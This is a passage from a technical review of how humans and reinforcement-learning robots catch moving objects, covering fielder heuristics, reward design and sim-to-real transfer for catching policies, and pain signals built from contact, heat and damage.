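It is hard to tell from ordinary catches which rule people use, because all of the theories predict successful catches and similar running paths. Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) therefore had people catch virtual balls whose vertical motion changed in mid-flight. The results fit optical acceleration cancellation, but not the linear optical trajectory or the theory that fielders predict the ball's path. Fielders also seem to follow the rule when it makes them look clumsy. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (McBeath, Nathan and colleagues, 2008) describes very high balls whose paths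 contain loops or cusps near the top, and which even professionals sometimes struggle to approach smoothly. According to Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015), fielders cancel optical acceleration for these balls too.

### Do people also predict?

*Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* reports an argument by Chodosh and colleagues that real fielders, such as the baseball player Willie Mays, look at the ball, predict where it will land, run there at full speed and wait. The fielders in McLeod and Dienes's experiments behaved quite differently, but they didn't have to turn away from the ball.

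Uncatchable balls pose a problem for the pure rule. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, fired tennis balls at six people and told them to call "no" as soon as they realised a ball was uncatchable. A runner can tell this from optical acceleration only when already running at top speed and still unable to cancel it. The participants called "no" after 1.42 seconds on average, while still below their top speed. They must have used other information, perhaps about how far away the ball was. People may still use optical acceleration to guide their running to balls they can catch.

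The strongest recent evidence for prediction comes from Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*. They propose that people combine what they see with two things they already know, the size of the ball and the strength of gravity. At launch, the remaining flight time is

$$T_c = \frac{2s\,\dot\gamma}{g\,\theta}$$

where $s$ is the ball's diameter, $\theta$ is the angle it takes up in the visual field, and $\dot\gamma$ is the rate at which its elevation angle is increasing. For a football 0.22 metres wide launched as in the table, the catcher at 25 metres sees an angle of 0.0088 radians and a rate of 0.4 radians per second. The formula gives 2.04 seconds, which is the correct flight time. Estimating how far forward or back the ball will land also requires the rate at which its image expands, a cue that matters for avoidance too.

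To test the idea, Aguado and López-Moliner raised or lowered gravity by 10% in a virtual world and analysed the movements of 11 people. Flight times came from the same range at every gravity level, so the ball had to rise faster in stronger gravity. Someone who assumed normal gravity would then expect it to stay up longer than it did. The participants' paths shifted in the direction this predicts. A controller based on cancelling optical acceleration did not reproduce the shift, even with extra parameters fitted to the data.

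The size of the effect suggests that people adjusted to most of the change. The model that best fitted their paths weighted Earth's gravity at 19% and the simulated gravity at 81%. When the simulated gravity is 10% stronger than Earth's, this weighting overestimates the flight time by only about 2%. The model also keeps revising its prediction as the catcher moves, rather than predicting the landing point from a single look. Under normal gravity, it produces nearly the same paths as the visual rule, so Aguado and López-Moliner see no contradiction with Fink's results.

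### When prediction is worth it

In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) argue that following visual rules and planning with a model are compatible. They simulated a catcher that always plans ahead using a model of the ball's flight, and checked whether its movements obey the visual rules.

The catcher sees the ball most accurately when looking straight at it, and runs more slowly backwards than forwards. At each step it chooses a plan with a low total penalty for its expected distance from the ball at the end, its uncertainty about the situation along the way and at the end, and the energy it uses. It carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan.

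Belousov and colleagues first simulated a situation from an experiment with people, in which a ball flies 15 metres in three seconds and the catcher starts about six metres from where it will land. The simulated catcher watched the ball throughout. The tangent of the elevation angle grew at an almost constant rate, the ball's direction stayed constant to within five degrees, and the image followed a nearly straight path. These regularities appeared without being programmed in, because watching the ball reduces uncertainty and the catcher had enough time to keep correcting its course.

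They then sent the ball over the catcher's head, too far to reach by running backwards. The catcher turned its back on the ball, ran forwards at full speed and turned round when it was close enough. None of the visual rules described this catch, even in the last steps when the catcher was watching the ball again.

In a third set of simulations, they varied the reaction delay and the amount of random disturbance in the ball's flight. Three conditions favour prediction:

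- The reaction delay is long compared with the flight. A baseball outfielder with a delay of 0.2 seconds has about three seconds to respond, whereas the catcher behind the batter may have only a fraction of a second.
- The agent's model of the flight is reliable. If wind or spin makes the ball's path uncertain, a long-range prediction is little better than a guess, and looking again is more useful.
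- The agent can't reach the ball in time while watching it.

The visual rules therefore describe good behaviour when the agent can see the ball throughout and has time to react. A path that fits a rule doesn't show whether an agent or a person has a predictive model. This catcher had one and followed the rules, but a much simpler controller that only cancels optical acceleration could produce the same path. The planner's solutions may also not be strictly optimal, because it plans only a limited distance ahead and assumes that its future observations will be the most likely ones.

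### A single image has no velocity

Both strategies require information about motion, which a learned agent lacks if it receives one camera image at a time. A rising ball and a falling ball can look identical in a still image, although they will land in different places.

The strategies also differ in how many images they need. Two images taken a known time apart give a velocity, which is enough to predict the landing point if the agent can also judge distance and has learned the effect of gravity. Measuring acceleration requires a third image. In the table, the catcher at 15 metres sees tangents of 0.18, 0.38 and 0.63 at successive quarter-seconds. The tangent rises by 0.20 and then by 0.25, so it is accelerating.

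This calculation is sensitive to small errors. If each reading of the tangent can be wrong by 0.01, the acceleration computed from three readings a quarter of a second apart can be wrong by up to 0.64 per second squared, nearly nine times the signal available at launch to the catcher at 25 metres. Spacing the readings further apart reduces the error but also delays the response. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can combine many readings instead of three.

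A network given enough images may still not learn to use them. In *Motion Perception in Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Objects* (2019), Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained simulated robot arms with PPO on four tasks. One arm had to catch balls that moved down a flat field and bounced off its sides, and another had to stay close to a ball that bounced around inside a square. In three dimensions, one arm had to catch balls flying in arcs, and another had to keep a ball in the air with a pad. Each episode lasted 250 steps, and each agent trained for 20 million steps on images of 84 by 84 pixels. The agents also received the state of their own arm, and in three dimensions they had two camera views at right angles.

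Amiranashvili and colleagues compared six kinds of agent. Some received only the current image, some received the last two images stacked together, and some received the current image and its difference from the previous one. Others had a recurrent layer, and others received a mask marking the moving object. The last group received optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each point in the image has moved. A small separate network, trained beforehand on 20,000 pairs of images from each task, supplied the flow.

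| Input | Flat tasks | Three-dimensional tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Two stacked images, or a recurrent layer | Hardly better than one image | Solved neither |
| Image and difference | Clearly better than stacking, and nearly as good as flow at following the ball | As good as flow at keeping the ball up |
| Image and mask | Worse than flow | Second to flow at catching |
| Image and flow | Best overall | Learned both |

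Stacking and differencing give the network the same information, since it can subtract one stacked image from the other. Surprisingly, the standard network did not learn to do this from reward alone. Larger networks learned useful motion features from stacked images on some tasks but failed on others, including catching in three dimensions. A mask shows where the ball is, so the additional benefit of flow probably comes from showing where the ball is going. The differences between inputs became smaller when the ball moved slowly.

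These experiments are several years old, and the rankings apply to small networks trained on simple scenes. They still suggest checking whether an agent can use its motion input before attributing a failure to its reward or training time. A designer can also avoid the problem by giving the policy the simulator's exact positions and velocities. This is useful for a teacher policy that will later train a policy restricted to images.

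Vastola and Rajan (2026) use a direct input of this kind in *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target*. Their agent receives a short list of numbers that determines how the target will move, such as its velocity in each direction. It then commits to all its movements at once, without observing the target again. Because the model is linear, Vastola and Rajan could solve for both the best policy and the course of learning. The agent tends to learn to reach the target before it learns to take an efficient path.

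Even when the agent has perfect information about the target, its best strategy in their model depends on the reward. If the agent loses reward only for effort and for its final distance from the target, it should move in a straight line towards the target's final position. If it also loses enough reward for being far from the target at every moment, it should chase the target's current position. A designer who rewards closeness at every step to speed up learning may therefore be training the agent to chase. Amiranashvili and colleagues avoided this in their three-dimensional catching task by basing the extra reward on the distance to where the ball was going to be.

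## Training the catch and testing it

To catch an object, the agent has to get a hand to the right place at the right time and then keep hold of the object. The designer therefore has to decide what counts as holding and how much to reward a hold.

### MIMo and the falling ball

One of the simplest catching tasks with a full hand uses a simulated infant called MIMo. In *MIMo*, Mattern, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) modelled its body on an average 18-month-old and covered it with touch sensors so that researchers could study how infants learn through their own movements. In the catching task, MIMo stands with its right arm stretched out while a ball drops onto its hand. The ball's size, mass and starting position vary between episodes. MIMo can move only its wrist and four fingers, and its thumb is locked to the side.

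The policy receives the positions and velocities of MIMo's joints, the touch readings and the ball's size, but no camera images. Because the simulator turns MIMo's head and eyes to follow the ball, the joint readings carry information about where the ball is and how it is moving. The network therefore doesn't have to extract motion from images, which Amiranashvili and colleagues found very difficult.

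The reward at each step is

$$r = \begin{cases} -100 & \text{if the ball falls past the hand} \\ 100 & \text{if MIMo has held the ball for one second} \\ N - c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $N$ is the number of body parts touching the ball and $c$ is a measure of muscular effort. The effort term counts strong muscles more heavily, to favour gripping with the fingers over moving the wrist. However, the formula divides it by the number of muscles, so $c$ stays far below 1 and a single extra part in contact outweighs any effort.

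Mattern and colleagues trained MIMo with PPO and with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience and gives the policy a bonus for varying its actions. They ran each algorithm with 10 random seeds, which determine the chance events in a training run. Both algorithms quickly learned two easier tasks, reaching for a ball and touching a chosen part of the body. SAC did worse than PPO at catching and standing up, and its results varied more between seeds. Mattern and colleagues suspect that PPO's more cautious updates made its learning steadier. However, the library's default settings also gave PPO hidden layers of 64 units and SAC hidden layers of 256, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the updates.

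Mattern and colleagues offer the task as an illustration and don't claim that infants learn to catch from rewards like these. At about 8 months, infants begin to predict an object's motion well enough to catch it. *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model* (2025) has since added bodies for ages from birth to 24 months, so an experimenter could now run the task with a body of roughly that age.

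### When touching can pay more than holding

MIMo acts 100 times per simulated second, so a one-second hold takes 100 steps, and an episode can last up to 800. Suppose five parts of the hand touch the ball throughout the hold. MIMo earns 5 on each of the first 99 steps and 100 on the last, for a total of 595, and the episode ends. If MIMo instead broke contact for a single step once a second, it would never complete a hold and could earn up to 3,960 over the full episode. Even with only one finger on the ball, it could earn up to 792 this way.

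*Sample environments*, the documentation for MIMo's code, defines a successful catch as touching the ball continuously for one second. A gap of one step therefore restarts the count. MIMo doesn't have to grip the ball, so a ball that lies on its open palm for a second counts as caught.

Discounting reduces the advantage of touching the ball indefinitely but doesn't remove it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common default, an agent on the last step of a hold can finish and receive 100, or break contact and carry on, which is worth about 98 for each part that stays in contact. The two choices are nearly equal with one part, but with five parts carrying on is worth about 490. MIMo could then drop the ball on every second release and still do better than by finishing the hold. It wouldn't need to track how long it had held the ball either, because it could bounce the ball lightly every half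 second and lose only 2% of the contact steps.

These sums show that the agent has an incentive to interrupt its holds, but not that any agent has done so. An agent that learns to keep the ball on its hand will complete holds long before it discovers the benefit of interrupting them, and training may never get that far. A designer can still remove the incentive easily by giving the reward of 100 once and letting the episode continue. In Animal-AI, ending the episode stopped a loss, which made harmful contact with the small bad sphere attractive. The flaw here is the reverse, because ending the episode stops the agent from collecting more reward and so makes success unattractive.

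A rising total reward could mean that MIMo is catching more balls or touching each ball for longer, so the number of completed holds is a better measure of the results.

### A reward for closing the fingers

MIMo's ball drops onto a waiting hand. *Catch It All!* (Shukla, Fay and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder problem of catching objects that a person tosses at a robot. The robot is a seated Unitree G1 humanoid with a five-fingered hand and one camera above its head. Some of the arm's joints can exert only 5 newton-metres, about enough to hold a one-kilogram weight at the end of a horizontal half-metre rod. One policy learned to catch underhand and another overhand. Both trained with PPO in a simulator, on seven simple shapes tossed from up to 2.75 metres in front of the robot and up to a metre to either side.

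The most important part of their reward is

$$\exp\bigl(-10\,(d - r)\bigr)$$

where $r$ is the object's approximate radius and $d$ is the distance from its centre to the fingertip farthest away, both in metres. For a ball with a radius of 4 centimetres, the term is 0.14 when the farthest fingertip is 24 centimetres from the centre, 0.37 at 14 centimetres, 0.82 at 6 centimetres and 1 when that fingertip reaches the surface. Because only the farthest finger counts, four fingers on the ball and one 10 centimetres off it earn the same 0.37 as five fingers all 10 centimetres off. The reward therefore grows only when the finger that lags behind closes in.

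The fingertip term is only about 0.00005 when the fingers are a metre from the object, which is too small to guide the arm. A second term, $\exp(-2d_{\text{palm}})$, depends on the distance from palm to object and is 0.14 at one metre. It rewards moving the hand to the object, and the fingertip term then rewards closing the hand around it. A smaller reward for keeping the object high discourages drops.

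Shukla and colleagues compared the fingertip term with four alternatives, keeping the other rewards and the curricula the same. Doubling the palm term instead gave a 73.8% success rate for underhand catches in the training simulator, not far below the 79.5% with the fingertip term. A contact reward, which increased as up to three fingers and the palm touched the object, gave only 9.0%. This reward resembles MIMo's count of parts in contact. It gives no credit for a finger that is still a centimetre away, whereas the fingertip term increases slightly with every millimetre the finger moves closer. A reward for the time the object spent in the hand gave 17.1%.

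Combining the fingertip and contact rewards gave 33.1%, much less than the fingertip reward alone. The contact reward may have encouraged the hand to touch the object before it could grip it. But Shukla and colleagues also halved the weight of the fingertip reward when they added the contact reward, so the contact reward may not be the only cause of the drop.

### Three curricula

In overhand catching, a policy that explores at random rarely gets the hand upright and in the right place. Shukla and colleagues therefore began with tosses aimed at a single point 10 centimetres above and 10 centimetres behind the hand's starting position. They then widened the target area until it covered all the overhand catches the arm can make. Underhand training didn't need this curriculum.

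A second curriculum concerns torque, the turning force at each joint. If a joint's limit is 5 newton-metres and the simulator always cuts torque to that limit, a command for 9 moves the arm exactly as a command for 5 would, so the policy gets no physical feedback that the command was too high. The software on the real G1 doesn't cut excessive commands. Shukla and colleagues first capped torque at the normal limit, so that the policy could explore safely, and gradually raised the cap to twice that limit. Torque above the normal limit then had its real effect on the arm, and the reward penalised it.

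The third curriculum raised the penalties on arm and hand movements, including those for excess torque, to 20 times their initial strength. Starting with low penalties matters because high ones early in training can teach an agent to avoid contact altogether.

### A teacher with exact positions and a student with a camera

In the real world, the robot has to locate the object with its camera. A small vision network finds the object in the image and estimates its position, but the estimates contain errors and stop when the object leaves the frame. Shukla and colleagues imitated these errors and gaps in simulation. A policy they trained directly on such data with reinforcement learning caught only 2.2% of underhand tosses and 5.8% of overhand ones.

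They got much further by training two policies, a teacher and a student. The teacher learns by reinforcement with the exact position of the object, which only a simulator can supply. The student learns to copy the teacher using the imperfect positions and a history covering the past second. In this procedure, called DAgger, the student controls the robot while the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each situation. If the student trained only on the teacher's catches, it would never learn how to recover from its own mistakes, since the teacher doesn't make them.

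The teacher caught 79.5% of underhand tosses and 60.0% of overhand ones in the training simulator, and the student caught 54.4% and 49.4%. This gap of 25 points underhand and 11 overhand comes mainly from the student's imperfect perception. The difference between the student and the directly trained policy reflects how each learned, provided that both had the same record of past observations. Copying the teacher gives the student a correct answer at every step, whereas a policy trained by reinforcement learning on poor data must learn to catch and to interpret its observations at the same time, with too few catches at first to guide either.

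*Reflex* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divided the training differently, into three stages. Its G1 stands and catches cardboard boxes between its forearms and chest, so the whole body has to take the impact. In the first stage, a policy learned to catch using the box's position and velocity. In the second, a small network learned to compress delayed and incomplete information about the box into eight numbers, which the controller used in place of the position and velocity. In the third, the controller stayed fixed, and a visual network learned to produce the same eight numbers from half a second of camera images and the camera's own motion.

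The student in *Catch It All!* copies actions, whereas the visual network in *Reflex* copies a description of the moving object. Jia and colleagues report a catch rate of 85.7% from camera images, compared with 87.9% when the simulator supplied the information about the box. Their test used one size of box thrown from 3 to 3.5 metres, which is a narrower task than catching small objects of many shapes, so the small loss doesn't show that their method is better than Shukla's.

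When the visual network received only the current frame, it could not measure velocity, and its catch rate fell by 36 points on throws aimed at the centre and 40 points on throws aimed 0.6 metres to one side. Without information about the camera's own motion, the rate fell by 10 and 23 points respectively, because an object's image also moves when the robot does. The DAgger step, which adds runs under the network's own control to the teacher's runs, made no measurable difference in this case.

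Computing time is another reason to separate control from vision. Jia and colleagues' simulator ran about 28,000 steps a second without images and 1,500 with them. The second stage took about 35 minutes, and would have taken roughly 11 hours if the simulator had drawn images throughout.

### Training on many balls at once

A simulator's friction, bounce and delays never quite match those of the real world. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which the simulator picks new values for these quantities in each episode so that the policy can't rely on one set. Shukla and colleagues randomised the object's mass, size, friction and bounce, the robot's own dynamics, the delays, and gravity. MIMo's catching code includes two modest forms of randomisation, both switched off by default. One disturbs the muscle commands, and the other makes the eyes follow a point slightly off the ball.

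Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, changed how the randomisation works. Their robot arm catches balls on a flat, slippery plate. The arm starts moving about a tenth of a second before the ball arrives. A ball that hits a stationary plate at 3 metres per second rebounds about 7 centimetres if it keeps 40% of its speed and about 22 centimetres if it keeps 70%, so a plate movement that works for one ball may lose another.

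In ordinary randomisation, each of these balls appears in a separate episode. Ren and colleagues put up to 200 balls with different properties into the same episode, all starting from the same position with the same velocity. The balls pass through one another, one movement of the plate acts on all of them, and the reward is the average over the set. The policy therefore has to learn movements that work reasonably well across the whole range. A separate network compresses the set into a list of numbers of fixed length, so the trained policy can also handle a single real ball.

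Their reward avoids the problem with MIMo's. At each step, a ball lying still on the plate gives a reward of 1, a ball falling straight towards it at 3 metres per second gives 0.93, and one rebounding straight up at 0.5 metres per second gives 0.51. A ball that has left the plate also reduces the reward by 1. No final bonus ends the episode early, so the policy has no reason to delay bringing the ball to rest.

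Training on many balls also produces more collisions, which alone could explain the policy's success. To check this, Ren and colleagues matched the number of balls. They trained one policy on 128 simulated robots with 50 balls each and a second on 6,400 robots with one ball each. With errors of about 2 centimetres in the observed position and 10 centimetres per second in the observed velocity, the shared-movement policy caught 89% of balls and the single-ball policy 73%. A policy trained on only 128 robots with one ball each caught 55%. So more collisions help, and sharing one movement across many balls helps further. Even 10 balls per robot gave much of the benefit.

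The method is limited because no single movement can suit all the balls if they drift too far apart. Ren and colleagues expect this to be a bigger problem in throwing than in catching, because throwing adds energy and amplifies small differences, while catching absorbs energy.

### What counts as a catch

The three studies with physical robots use different definitions of success, and some results depend on the definition. In Ren and colleagues' real trials, the ball had to stay on the plate for at least 10 seconds. A hand-written controller that followed the ball's estimated velocity met this standard in 3 of 60 trials, but only because the ball got stuck in a gap between the plate and the robot's finger.

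Jia and colleagues count an interception when the box slows to below 1 metre per second near the robot's body. For a catch, the robot also has to support the box at the chest between its wrists for 0.6 seconds. In simulation, under a similar rule for a sustained hold, the robot intercepted 86.1% of throws with a large box but caught only 39.7%. With a small box, the figures were 58.1% and 25.5%. The controller had never learned to adjust its hold to the size of the box. Better vision wouldn't have solved the problem with small boxes, because the catch rate was just as low when the simulator supplied the box's state.

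A catch can also leave the robot in a bad position. Jia and colleagues trained six controllers by the same method and measured how often the torso tilted by 38 degrees or more. One controller caught 91.7% of throws but tilted that far in 72% of them. Another caught 86.2% and tilted that far in only 1%. The second is probably better for a robot that has to carry the box away.

### New objects and changed physics

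Shukla and colleagues tested their catching policy in simulation on seven irregular objects and six long ones, none of which appeared in training. Success fell by about 5 points on the irregular objects and about 20 on the long ones. Long objects tumble quickly, and the policy receives their position and dimensions but not their rotation. The weakness therefore comes from the policy's inputs, and more training on long objects might not remove it.

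Bounce had much less effect. The policy caught objects that rebound strongly about as often as objects that stay where they land, which suggests that the fingers close in time to stop the rebound. Mass and volume had little effect up to 0.6 kilograms and 1,000 cubic centimetres, but success fell by about 20 points for very large values. In a stricter test, Ren and colleagues gave the plate balls that bounced more than any in training. Policies trained with many balls at once again did better than those trained with one.

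Changing the simulator alters many things at once, because each simulator computes contact and friction differently. A policy can come to rely on the quirks of one simulator, and the training results won't show it. Shukla and colleagues trained their policies in IsaacGym and then ran them in MuJoCo, the simulator that MIMo uses. The table gives their success rates in per cent.

| Policy | IsaacGym, underhand | IsaacGym, overhand | MuJoCo, underhand | MuJoCo, overhand |
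|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 79.5 | 60.0 | 81.6 | 22.1 |
| Teacher without the torque curriculum | 75.2 | 51.4 | 43.8 | 8.8 |
| Teacher with palm distance as its only grasp reward | 73.8 | 58.5 | 16.2 | 8.2 |
| Student | 54.4 | 49.4 | 56.3 | 37.0 |

In IsaacGym, the training simulator, the first three policies perform similarly at underhand catching. In MuJoCo, removing the torque curriculum lowers performance by 38 points, and removing the fingertip reward lowers it by 65. The first comparison isolates how the policy learned to use force, and the second isolates what it learned to do with its fingers. A designer who tested only in IsaacGym could have dropped both features because they seemed to make little difference.

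The student's overhand result in MuJoCo is surprising because it beats its teacher's by 15 points. Learning from noisy positions may have made the student less dependent on precise timing, although Shukla and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The IsaacGym tests kept all the randomisation from training, while the MuJoCo tests left out most of it, so the slight rise in the underhand rates doesn't mean that MuJoCo has easier physics.

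Small differences in such tables may not be meaningful. Shukla and colleagues ran 32,768 tosses per policy in IsaacGym, so their margins of error are tiny, but these reflect variation between tosses, not between training runs. Jia and colleagues trained six controllers that differed only in their random seed, and their scores ranged from 81.6% to 91.7%. A four-point gap between two single policies could therefore be luck, though a 38-point gap is very unlikely to be.

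### On physical robots

All three groups moved their policies to a real robot without training them any further there.

| Study | Task | Catches |
|---|---|---|
| Shukla and colleagues | Nine unfamiliar objects, underhand | 14 of 36 |
| Shukla and colleagues | Nine unfamiliar objects, overhand | 13 of 36 |
| Ren and colleagues | Four kinds of ball, flat plate | 41 of 60 |
| Jia and colleagues | Box thrown from 2.5 metres | 13 of 20 |
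| Jia and colleagues | Box thrown from 5 metres | 8 of 20 |
| Jia and colleagues | Box thrown from 7 metres | 3 of 20 |

The catch rates can't be used to rank the methods, because the tests differed. Ren and colleagues released their balls from a ramp and tracked them with two cameras. Their robot also caught every kind of test ball when a person threw it. Shukla and colleagues used only the camera on the robot, and some of their objects, such as a bag of crisps and soft toys, change shape on contact, which their simulator can't reproduce.

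Ren and colleagues' comparison of their own policies is more informative, because they used the same robot, balls and ramp for each. The policy trained with 200 balls at once caught 41 of 60, and the one trained with single balls caught 8. The single-ball policy moved the robot sensibly towards the ball, but errors in the observed position made the robot jerk, which often knocked the ball off the plate or pushed the robot to its power limit.

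In Shukla and colleagues' tests, the real robot caught 38.9% of underhand tosses and 36.1% of overhand ones, well below the student's 54.4% and 49.4% in simulation. The size of the drop is uncertain because, with 36 tosses, the true underhand rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 55%. The differences between kinds of object are even less certain. The robot caught 6 of 12 plush objects and 3 of 12 deformable ones when they were thrown underhand, but 4 plush and 5 deformable ones when they were thrown overhand. The results still show that it can catch unfamiliar objects some of the time. Human skill is hard to transfer to this robot by remote control, as an expert operator steering a similar set-up caught only 3 of 44 objects because the control link was too slow.

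Jia and colleagues compared their robot with three people, who each tried to catch 20 throws at each distance. The people caught 85% at 2.5 metres, 68% at 5 metres and 28% at 7 metres, while the robot caught 65%, 40% and 15%. Because the people also caught fewer throws at longer distances, part of the robot's decline is due to the throws themselves.

The robot's missed catches have at least two further causes. At 2.5 metres, the robot caught 65% of throws, compared with 90% in simulation. Delay probably explains some of this gap. In simulation, a delay of 60 milliseconds between image and action reduced catches from 88% to 73%. The median delay on the hardware was 69 milliseconds, although Jia and colleagues measured it with an earlier vision system. At 5 metres, the catch rate was only 43% even in simulation, because almost every throw was faster than any in training and the visual network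 had learned from throws of 3 to 3.5 metres. With exact information about the box, the same controller caught 80%. Adding longer throws to the visual training raised the simulated rate to 76%, but Jia and colleagues have not yet tried that version on the robot.

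## Building a pain signal from contact and damage

An agent has to touch an object to catch it, so contact alone can't be its pain signal. A ball that settles in the palm and a brick that lands on the fingers both produce contact. To mark only the brick as harmful, a designer has to choose which physical quantity to measure, how much of it counts as harm, how long the signal lasts, and which parts of the agent receive it.

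### What to sense

Force or pressure is the obvious basis for a pain signal. Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026), in *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, covered an industrial robot arm with ten air-filled pads and measured the change in pressure inside each pad about 25 times a second. The readings show which pad someone is touching, but not where on the pad. The same push can also give different readings depending on the contact area, the location and the speed of the arm. This is less of a problem in a simulator, which computes the contact forces itself.

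A slow squeeze and a sharp blow can reach the same peak pressure, but the rate of change helps distinguish them. *A Bioinspired Perceptual Sensor for Spatiotemporal Decoding of Haptic and Pain Stimuli* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skin with two kinds of sensor, mounted on a robot hand. One kind produces a voltage within 5 milliseconds of a change in pressure. The other responds in 31 milliseconds by changing its electrical resistance, and holds its reading for as long as the pressure lasts. Qiu and colleagues use the fast sensors to locate and time each touch and the slower ones for the pain signal.

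Heat can do damage without force. In *Bio-inspired Reflex System for Learning Visual Information for Resilient Robotic Manipulation*, Junge, Qiu and Hughes put a temperature sensor on a gripper's finger. In *A Bio-mimetic Neuromorphic Model for Heat-evoked Nociceptive Withdrawal Reflex in Upper Limb*, Wang, Guadarrama Olvera and colleagues (2025) heated a cell of robot skin with a lamp.

Loads that are harmless individually can cause harm as they accumulate. In *Evolving Afferent Architectures*, Maass, Janzen and colleagues (2026) simulated a bricklayer's knee over a working life and computed the stress, strain and shear in the joint.

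Finally, a simulator can compute damage directly. *OopsieVerse* (2026) describes a simulator for robot manipulation that subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the damage done to any object. A policy trained from scratch to put down a plate completed the task safely more than 80% of the time with this penalty, but almost never with the task reward alone, which gave it no incentive to avoid damage. A damage penalty can therefore be enough to train a policy to handle objects safely without demonstrations.

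A pain signal based on damage measures what the designer wants to prevent, but it registers only after the damage has happened, and it scores a near miss the same as a wide one. Force, heat and strain give earlier and more graded information, but they only predict harm. A firm handshake, for example, may produce as much force as a damaging knock.

### Where the threshold lies

Babayeva and colleagues convert pressure into a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the arm withdraws. They measure pressure in hectopascals (hPa). Atmospheric pressure is about 1,000 hPa. The number is 0 below 6 hPa, then rises smoothly to 0.35 at 12 hPa and to its maximum of 1 at 20 hPa and above. A press of 9 hPa gives 0.175, and one of 16 hPa gives 0.675.

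The value 0.35 comes from an experiment in which people received stimuli at one to four times their pain threshold. Their arms did not measurably move at one and two times the threshold. The elbow bent by 2.3 degrees at three times and by 6.5 degrees at four times, and 2.3 divided by 6.5 is 0.35. Withdrawal therefore began well above the pain threshold, which is another reason to keep the reflex and the feeling separate. Babayeva and colleagues found the pressures of 6, 12 and 20 hPa by trying out their own arm and skin, rather than from an experiment like this one.

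They first considered a version in which the number jumped from 0 to 0.35 at 6 hPa and from 0.35 to 1 at 12 hPa. A reading that wavered between 11.9 and 12.1 hPa would then have switched the arm between about a third of its full withdrawal and all of it. When the signal drives learning, a sharp threshold also has the same weakness as the all-or-nothing score in Block Catch, because the agent gets no credit for a slightly softer hit.

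A threshold set for one sensor can't be applied directly to another. The pain signal of Qiu and colleagues crosses its threshold when the pressure on the skin's surface reaches 12.8 kilopascals (128 hPa). That is about 21 times the change in air pressure inside a pad at which the padded arm starts to withdraw. Because the two sensors measure different pressures, these figures don't show which robot is more sensitive.

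If an agent must also catch objects, its pain threshold has to be above the forces of a good catch and below the forces that cause harm. If these ranges overlap, force alone cannot separate them, and the designer needs a second measurement, such as how long the force lasts or where it acts on the body.

### How long the signal lasts

Whether Qiu and colleagues' robot hand withdraws from a press depends on how long the press lasts. At 10 kilopascals, the hand stayed in place after 0.21 seconds of pressure but withdrew after 0.49 seconds. The slower sensor drives a transistor with a film of chitosan, a material derived from shells. Pressure moves protons in the film, and the signal builds up because they take time to drift back.

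An earlier injury also makes the signal stronger for a while. A light press of 4 kilopascals produced no noticeable pain signal. The same light press produced a stronger response 1.4 seconds after a hard press of 46 kilopascals, but only the usual response 4 seconds after it. The effect resembles the tenderness of injured skin and wears off without any instruction from the controller.

The controller's memory lasts longer. After the painful 0.49-second press, it lowered its threshold, and the hand withdrew from the next press of 10 kilopascals after 0.06 seconds. The hand would now also withdraw from the 0.21-second press that had been harmless before. A designer who lets harm lower the threshold has to decide when to raise it again, or the agent will withdraw from more and more of what it touches.

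Repeated weak stimuli can add up in the same way. Wang and colleagues modelled the reflex with spiking neurons, which exchange brief pulses as nerve cells do. Three sensory neurons, which start responding at 38, 43 and 50°C, drive an interneuron, which drives a motor neuron. Activity fades gradually between pulses, so a burst of heat too weak to fire the motor neuron still leaves some activity behind. The next burst starts from a higher level, and a series of weak bursts can set off the reflex. Wang and colleagues also fed heat recordings to simulations of three other designs, including the EPFL gripper's circuit with its threshold at 43.7°C, and none of them added up repeated heat in this way.

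They also trained their network to match the strength of human withdrawal, which grows by a factor of 1.268 for each extra degree, or roughly doubles every three degrees. The experiment did not test whether an arm that used the network's output would suffer less damage.

### Where the signal goes

A pain signal can trigger a reflex that overrides the policy's commands. It can also serve as a penalty in the reward, which changes the policy during training but does not affect the contact in progress. A third option is to give the policy the signal as an observation, so it can respond immediately.

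The accumulated signal works best when it both affects the reward and is included in the policy's observations. Suppose a joint is safe for ten steps under load and suffers damage after that. If the policy observes only the present load, it can't distinguish step 3 from step 30, and training can only make it more or less careful at both. If it also observes the accumulated signal, it can learn to keep lifting at step 3 and rest at step 30. If the signal is included only in the observations, the agent can distinguish the two steps, but resting doesn't increase its reward.

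The gripper of Junge and colleagues adds a fourth destination, since it uses the pain signal to label images.

| System | What it senses | Persistence | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babayeva and colleagues | Pressure in arm pads | None beyond the reflex movement | Reflex |
| Qiu and colleagues | Pressure on the hand | Builds with duration, then leaves the hand more sensitive | Reflex |
| Wang and colleagues | Heat | Repeated bursts add up | Reflex strength |
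| Junge and colleagues | Heat | Holds until the gripper has let go | Reflex and image labels |
| *OopsieVerse* | Damage to objects | None, since each penalty matches new damage | Reward |
| Maass and colleagues | Stress, strain and shear | Builds and decays | Observations and reward |

The weight of the penalty is a separate choice. Too high a weight can make the agent avoid contact, as in Shukla and colleagues' curriculum.

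### Afferent learning

Afferent nerves carry signals from the body towards the brain and spinal cord. Maass and colleagues call their method afferent learning, because it shapes the sensors as well as the policy that uses them. Each of their artificial sensors works in three steps.

First, it combines the measurements into a single number, $u = w \cdot x$, where $x$ is the list of measurements and $w$ a list of weights scaled to length 1. With weights of 0.8 on stress, 0.6 on strain and 0 on shear, a stress of 0.7 and a strain of 0.4 give $u = 0.56 + 0.24 = 0.8$. Secondly, it compares $u$ with a threshold $\theta$. Thirdly, it adds the result to a running level that leaks away over time:

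$$a(t) = (1-\beta)\,a(t-1) + \beta\,\sigma\bigl(\alpha\,(u(t)-\theta)\bigr)$$

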